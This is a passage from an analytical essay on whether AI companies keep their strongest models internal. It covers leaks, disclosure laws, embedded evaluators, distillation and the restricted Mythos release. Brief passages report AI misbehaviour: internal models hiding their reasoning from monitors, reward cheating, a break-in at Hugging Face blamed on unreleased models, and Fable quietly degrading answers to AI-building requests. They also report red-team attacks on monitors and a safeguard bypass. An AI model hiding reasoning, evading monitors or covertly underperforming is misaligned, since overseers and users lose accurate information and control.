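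Trade-secret law forbids a departing researcher to take files or use a former employer's secret methods. But the researcher will still remember which approaches failed, and a rival who avoids them saves a lot of compute. California refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Britain allows more of them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some staff there not to work for competitors for up to a year. A year is much longer than a four-month lead, so this is one of the few measures that might protect a method.

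### What staff gain from disclosure

Employees who own shares want to sell them at a price that reflects what the company can do. Suppose investors value the company at $100 billion but would value it at $150 billion if they knew about its model. An employee with 0.01% of the shares could sell them for $10 million now or $15 million after the company announces the model.

If the company is listed on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has been since November, that employee may not be able to sell. US law generally bars insiders from trading on important facts that the public doesn't have. Plans that schedule sales in advance help only people who set them up before they learned the secret. Shares can make staff willing to wait a few months, since a longer lead may raise the eventual price. But a company that meant to keep its secret for years would be paying people in shares they couldn't sell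 during that time.

Researchers also want credit for their work. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model. Everybody learned from the announcement roughly what the model could do, but outsiders still couldn't use it. To keep the capability secret as well, Anthropic would have had to ask the mathematician not to reveal one of the most famous results in mathematics. Few people would agree to that for long, and those who did would have little to show their next employer.

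Some staff want a say over projects they think are dangerous. Coxon's resignation letter, which warned about the race to build more powerful AI, drew more than 100 million views within days. Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The New York City Council then listed Coxon as a witness for a hearing at the request of its speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). One reason for secrecy is to avoid officials' attention, but a credible insider can attract it with a general warning that reveals no technical details.

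### Whether pay or contracts could keep them quiet

The company could reward staff with a share of the profits without announcing the model. If internal use earned $2 billion a year and the company gave a tenth of it to the 500 people who knew about the model, each would get $400,000. They would also have a reason to stay quiet, because competition would shrink their next payment.

Profit sharing suits trading better than research, because a firm whose research lead hasn't earned anything yet has no profit to share. A rival can also offer employees more. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but the 20 who know the training method are the most likely to.

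Secrecy agreements discourage employees from talking, but the agreements can themselves cause a scandal. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped the terms.

Money and contracts do little to keep staff quiet when they think the company is doing something dangerous. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

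Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired safety researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, which the company disputes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, while OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust".

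The three fired researchers also warned in an open letter that the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If so, each remaining employee became less likely to talk. But dismissals can also make people angry enough to call a reporter anonymously. Less than two months later, Axios found plenty of people willing to discuss OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models.

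### Betting on inside knowledge

An employee can also profit from a secret by betting on it, without telling anyone. Early in 2026 OpenAI told staff it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired's original report, says that OpenAI's policies forbid this and that the company gave no details of the bets.

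Insiders may have placed other bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a count of 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including some on the release dates of OpenAI's products. A well-timed bet from a new account looks suspicious but doesn't prove that an insider placed it.

Prosecutors have since brought criminal charges against a Google software engineer. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), he allegedly used Google's search data to bet on which celebrities would top its annual search rankings, and the federal commodities regulator filed a civil complaint the same day as the criminal charges. The bets did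 not involve AI models.

These are still allegations. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls this kind of insider-trading charge novel. The engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

For an AI company, the money matters less than what the bets reveal. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes how insiders' bets have revealed military plans. A large bet moves the odds, which anyone can see. Staff at a company that released nothing would have no launch dates to bet on, but they could still bet that an AI would solve a famous problem by a certain date, and rivals would notice if the odds suddenly jumped.

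Employees could also trade shares in companies that the model was about to hurt. Unlike the AI firm, an employee who did so secretly would be misusing someone else's information and could face dismissal or prosecution.

### What two dozen sources told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills published an account of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, including whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies this.

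The story made the debate public but apparently not the methods, and it contains very little that a competitor could use. It omits the models' test scores, their size and how many months ahead they are. It explains that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can teach a model to cheat for a higher score, but researchers have discussed that openly for years.

Mills was writing for general readers and may have left out technical details she knew. People who talk to a reporter because they are worried about safety also don't want to help a competitor. Someone who wanted to sell a method would go straight to the buyer, and no article would appear.

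The story does suggest that one in 1,000 is a believable rate. If the two companies together employed 10,000 people and 24 of them spoke to Axios within a month, the rate would be 2.4 in every 1,000. But some of the sources may have worked elsewhere. Both companies had also already shown the public results from unreleased models, and confirming that colleagues are arguing about such models is a smaller step than revealing one that nobody outside has heard of. The rate also can't account for secrets that didn't get out, because nobody can count them.

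### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access at Anthropic much like that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

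Adding six inspectors hardly changes the chance of a leak, but their job is to tell the public what they find. Redactions can protect the training method but can't easily hide the model's existence, because a report on how fast a company is improving makes little sense without mentioning the model. METR's earlier study of Anthropic revealed the pace of progress but not the methods behind it.

Evaluators can also find problems that staff have missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

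A company that wanted secrecy could avoid much of this. The agreements are voluntary, so it could end them, although rivals would wonder why. It could also ask for a delay of a few months, which might outlast its lead. The evaluators are there to study safety and the pace of research, so they might never examine a subsidiary that used the model to trade shares.

### What the law makes companies tell officials

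California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper find that the two laws treat internal use in almost the same way. A large AI developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send officials a confidential summary of them every quarter.

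Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states allow only 24 hours.

New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper say its law doesn't protect whistleblowers. California has no register, but its law does protect employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company has to give them an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on its investigation. The law protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so it wouldn't cover an employee who told a newspaper about a profitable trading model.

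A company that followed these laws could hide a powerful model from the public, but it would have trouble hiding one from the state. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that make this harder to rely on:

- **Unclear scope.** Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can argue that it is still only testing a model that does real work every day.
- **Outdated assessments.** A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. Each change may seem too small to report, although together they produce a much more capable system.
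- **One-sided information.** Officials get summaries, not test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what a company says.

An Illinois law will partly close the last gap. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The revenue threshold in state laws leaves another gap, which matters particularly for full withholding. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California uses the same threshold. A laboratory that lives on investors' money and sells nothing, like Safe Superintelligence, could fall below it. Anthropic would remain covered if its earnings from internal use came close to replacing its sales. But the penalties would do little to deter it, because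 New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

The European Union's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think includes internal use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they don't think the exemption would cover a model that speeds up a company's commercial development. They expect European regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents. The detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the company places the model on the market.

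That last conclusion is uncertain, because Kwon and Casper also cite a passage of the Act that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If regulators apply the passage to internal systems, they could ask for the detailed report as well.

A US federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know that the bill covered a company, and Kwon and Casper find no effective way to enforce it against a model that never leaves the company.

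| Information | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework in California and New York | The public |
| Report on a new model in California and New York | The public, but only when outsiders get access to the model |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | State officials |
| Critical safety incidents | State officials |
| Embedded evaluators' findings | The public, after any redactions and delays |

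State officials may share some of these reports with other parts of government, so more people would learn about the model than the company had told. None of the rules requires the company to give its method to competitors or let anyone else use the model.

### What else companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that a company's reports on an internal model could cover how it compares with the models on sale, what work it does, how long it runs without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They could also include the safeguards, the uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

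The company would publish test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The scores would often reveal a capability before a four-month lead ended. Other information, such as the share of computing used for internal models, could go only to regulators or to outside experts who had signed secrecy agreements. News of a sudden increase in that share could prompt rivals to speed up their own research.

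The paper concedes that summaries can't remove every risk to a company's reputation, since regulators may dislike what they find, but argues that the company is still better off finding such problems early. That is a fair argument about safety, but it is less persuasive to a company whose profits depend on keeping its model's capabilities secret.

The proposal covers only models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. It would not cover a model that only traded shares or designed drugs, even if that model earned the company billions.

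## Selling weaker models while keeping the best one inside

Under partial withholding, an AI company keeps its best model for internal use and sells weaker ones. Customers keep paying, and rivals can't buy the company's best tool.

### How a company makes a weaker model to sell

The company could keep selling an older model, but it can usually make a better product by distillation. It has its large private model answer millions of questions of the kind customers ask, discards the answers that fail an automatic check, and trains a smaller model on the rest. The smaller model usually comes close to the large one on common tasks, such as summarising a contract, because the training examples cover them well. It falls further behind on long or unusual tasks.

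Smaller models also need fewer chips to run, so a company that kept 75 units of compute for itself and used 25 for customers, as in the earlier allocation example, could serve more customers with the same 25.

If a firm distils its product from its private model, rivals who distil the product get a copy of a copy. Suppose each round of distillation preserves 80% of a model's success rate on hard tasks. If the private model solves 90% of them, the product solves 72% and a rival's copy about 58%. The rival can improve its copy with further training, so selling a weaker model limits the harm from copying but doesn't end it.

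The company can also sell its best model and block some uses of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Selected partners get Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at least 95% of early Fable sessions ran entirely on the stronger model.

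### Rivals' products set the minimum

Customers compare a company's product with what its rivals sell, because they can't use its private model. The company therefore needs a product about as good as its rivals' best, however good its private model is. Suppose the private model is six months ahead of anything rivals sell, and the company's profit depends on its product as follows.

| What the company sells | Profit from customers per quarter | Most that rivals could gain by copying it |
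|---|---|---|
| Its private model, six months ahead of rivals' products | $12 billion | 6 months |
| A model one month ahead | $10 billion | 1 month |
| A model level with rivals' products | $7 billion | Nothing |
| A model three months behind | $2 billion | Nothing |

Selling the model one month ahead of rivals costs the company $2 billion a quarter and keeps five months of progress from them. Withholding every model would cost another $10 billion a quarter and protect only the last month. Selling a model worse than the rivals' products would lose customers and protect nothing. The profit figures are invented, but they show why a company might withhold much of its progress and still have no reason to leave the market.

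The company can't hold back as much once a rival launches something better. If rivals' best product improves by three months, a model that was one month ahead is now two months behind. To be a month ahead again, the company has to release a model four months ahead of the rivals' old products. Only two months of its original six-month lead then stay private, plus whatever progress it has made since. The private model is partly a reserve that lets the company respond quickly to launches, but each response uses some of it up.

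If two companies both hold back their best models, either can win customers by releasing a slightly better model than the other sells, and the other then has to respond. They could end up selling nearly the best models they have, unless both value a private lead more than the customers or some rule stops both from releasing better models.

Withholding a model for a month gives a company a larger advantage when AI is improving faster. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It uses a forecast from the AI Futures model, in which the newest AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a three-month-old one makes it roughly twice as fast. By February 2029, the newest AI makes it 84 times as fast and a three-month-old one nine times. The same three-month gap would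 let the company's staff do this research 1.4 times as fast as its customers in June 2028 and nine times as fast in February 2029.

Forecasts this precise are mostly guesswork, and according to the essay, the gap would probably be smaller outside software research. Faster progress would also make customers less patient. A buyer might stay with a supplier if research went 1.4 times slower than with a rival's product, but would be unlikely to stay if it went nine times slower. So even on this forecast, a company couldn't offer its customers a much weaker product than its rivals do.

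### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

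Of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a broader prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. At least seven of those 17 did not clearly predict internal use when asked the narrower question.

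| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or stopping the ability from spreading | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Customers' specialised uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets getting out anyway | 3 |

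One interview could contain several reasons, so the counts don't show which reasons people found decisive. For example, ten participants mentioned the need for money, but only four predicted public release.

One participant who stressed compute suggested that $100,000 of it might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. But a company that uses compute for research gives up the revenue it could have earned by using it to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 6.8 times what it spent on computing for customers. At that rate, $100,000 of compute would bring in $680,000 from sales, and the research would be worth only about 1.5 times that amount.

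A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secret internal models, because companies have to show investors growing revenue. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said, and guessed that a company had to raise $20 billion a year. Anthropic raised about nine times that in May and November 2026. A researcher at a leading company pointed out that such companies' customers know far more than they do about every field except AI, which gives the companies a strong incentive to sell.

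The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues found participants through literature searches, conference workshops and personal contacts, and people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share expecting internal use could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Field alone identified the recurring reasons, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way. Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants by whether they expected internal use or public release.

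The answers also don't separate full from partial withholding. At least one participant expected a company to keep its best research model internal and sell everything else. Participants generally used "internal use" to mean no public or commercial release, which could still allow access by government agencies.

The participants who mentioned government thought it might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one expected an FBI raid. The US government did intervene in June 2026, but it took a public model off the market.

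### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Fortune revealed in March 2026, after a data leak, that Anthropic had a new and much stronger model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it didn't plan to make that version generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

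Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. They shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to make models of this strength available to everyone, but first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less capable Opus model. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

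Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company about to sell shares has good reason to put its best product on the market, so the filing might explain the release but not the delay.

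Scarce compute might explain the delay. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic couldn't sell it widely until it had signed new compute deals. Anthropic did have trouble meeting demand. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), subscriptions would include Fable 5 only until 22 June, and Anthropic would add it back when it had enough capacity.

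Anthropic gave a lot of compute away to organisations that could fix security flaws. A company that was merely short of compute would have sold the little it had to whoever paid most. Anthropic also included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, and a company worried mainly about copying would have had little reason to do that. Both choices fit the safety explanation better than the commercial ones, although Anthropic may well have had more than one reason.

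A few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that Anthropic understood officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that it disabled the models for every customer to comply. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

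Because of the delay and the government's order, Anthropic's strongest model was on general sale for only a few days of the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter. Customers were buying its weaker models, which were evidently good enough to compete with rivals' models. Nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos from April, and it may not have had the chips to serve many more customers. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a company can hold back its strongest model for a few months and keep growing.

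### Selling everything except help with AI research

At launch, Fable 5 also had limits that users couldn't see. When a customer asked for help building a leading language model, Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less effective, for instance by altering the prompt. Anthropic soon changed this policy. According to Stratechery, Fable now passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the customer.

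This may be the cheapest kind of partial withholding. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If those requests brought in average revenue, refusing all of them would have cost about $5 million of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue. Competitors would lose the model's help with the work that could harm Anthropic most. The models still topped Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so Anthropic had a leading product to sell to everyone else.

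The limits would slow a determined competitor but not stop it, because they are hard to enforce. A rival can split a project into pieces that look like ordinary programming, or use an older model for the parts that Fable won't help with.

Anthropic said the limits were for safety, because it didn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A company that only wanted to hinder its competitors would have blocked much the same requests, and users disagreed about what Anthropic was doing. In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, one researcher found that Fable refused questions about pretraining even for toy models, and thought this had more to do with competition than safety. Another had spent the day researching small models of unusual design without trouble.

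The limits also affected AI safety researchers. A commenter wrote that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the limits. Security professionals could apply for exemptions from the hacking safeguards, but another commenter knew of no similar programme for AI research. If Anthropic's only concern had been careless developers, it would have had good reason to exempt trusted safety researchers early. METR's staff have had much broader access since October, but that arrangement covers only a handful of people.

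### Proofs from models nobody can buy

Companies can also demonstrate a private model's abilities by publishing its work. Anthropic did this with the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

A company can publish its model's proofs to signal to customers that a better product may be on the way, which gives them a reason not to switch, and to show investors that its research is going well. Sam Altman tried to send a similar signal in early September, shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Others can check a published proof instead of relying on the company's word. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed, and a model that excels at mathematics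 may not be much better than the public one at a customer's work.

Altman's remark promised customers these models soon, and OpenAI can't keep making such promises indefinitely without releasing something. A company that used proofs to keep customers waiting would eventually lose them to a rival selling a better product.

### The debate over keeping future models internal

Mills reports that by November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be made safe enough to release. Faisal (2026), summarising her story in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that staff were debating whether the companies should keep these models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

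The option of narrower products closely resembles the business strategy Kantrowitz had described in July, but Mills' sources arrived at it because they were worried about safety. In June, Stratechery had predicted that Anthropic would restrict direct access to its models, sell more tools for particular kinds of work, and give safety as the reason.

Keeping a model back could have the same commercial result whether the company is waiting for better safeguards or trying to get further ahead. Either way, its own researchers use the model while customers and rivals go without, so it forgoes the same sales and gets the same head start. If it keeps the model back for four months, its accounts won't show which reason it had.

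The employees who spoke to Mills feared instead that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing dangerous models. This suggests that they expect selling models to be more profitable than withholding them, at least in the near future. If they are right, commercial pressure will work against keeping models internal, and a company that did so anyway would be sacrificing profit.

Withholding only the best model would reduce that sacrifice, particularly if customers are slow to use the models they already have. In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, one reader asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another suggested that they could keep improving and distilling the models they sell, giving customers better and cheaper products but never the largest model from the latest pretraining run. The author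 thought revenue might also grow for some time as more businesses adopted models like Mythos, but saw only about a 10% chance that these would be the last widely available generation.

A company would also keep learning from its customers. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription could buy $8,000 worth of use from Anthropic or $14,000 worth from OpenAI, and suggests that the companies sell so cheaply partly to see how people use their models. That information would be less useful if the private model were much stronger than the one on sale, because customers would never try the hardest jobs the private model could do.

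### What the companies say about hoarding

In July 2026, Altman rejected hoarding the technology, saying he wanted to give it to everyone. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing," he added, according to Big Technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning in August and said people should "deeply control the future".

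Neither Altman's July statement nor his December remark commits OpenAI to releasing its best model while it is still the best. The July statement rules out keeping a model from the public for good but sets no limit on the delay, so OpenAI could use a model internally for six months and then sell it without breaking his word. The December remark leaves even more room for delay, because it prioritized limits on self-improving AI over early public access.

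Asked about the November debate, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

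Anthropic's statement makes it harder for the company to defend withholding a model as a safety measure. If internal use is also dangerous, a company that withholds a model for safety has to explain why its staff still use it.

Altman has also praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Limits on development would restrict companies' internal use as well as their sales. A rule that only banned releasing powerful models would let every company keep its private lead without losing customers to a rival that released one, so companies that wanted to profit from internal use would much prefer it.

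### How to tell a safety delay from a profit strategy

It is easier to check what a company does with the model it withholds than whether its executives are sincere. Asking about their sincerity also doesn't help much. Stratechery thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that are good for the business.

Whether a company can reasonably use a model it won't sell depends on the danger it is worried about. In April, Anthropic's stated worry was that outsiders would use Mythos to attack computer systems. Its own staff were unlikely to do that, so it could reasonably let them use the model while keeping it from the public. In November, employees were worried about models that people can't reliably control, and keeping such a model inside reduces that risk much less. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for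 the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a company won't sell a model because it is too hard to control, that doesn't explain why it runs the model at full speed for research.

A delay for that kind of danger should therefore restrict the company's own work too. OpenAI's security restrictions on Astra in August sharply cut one kind of training for such models. Anthropic's delay to pretraining was similar. Both are better evidence of a safety motive than a late release would be, because they held up each company's own research.

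It also helps if the company says in advance what has to change before it will release the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos when it said it needed better safeguards. Outsiders could then test those safeguards, and somebody found a way around them within days, although Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known. A company withholding a model for profit could also name a condition, but it would want to keep the condition vague so that it could choose the release date.

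If a company releases a model just after a rival does, we can't infer much about why it had held the model back. Once a rival sells an equally dangerous model, holding back does less for safety and loses more customers, so a company with either motive would probably release its own.

The clearest sign that a company was keeping a model inside for profit would be if it called the model too dangerous to sell and then used it to trade shares or compete with its own customers. Inspectors inside the company could look for this if their agreements let them see its commercial work as well as its research.
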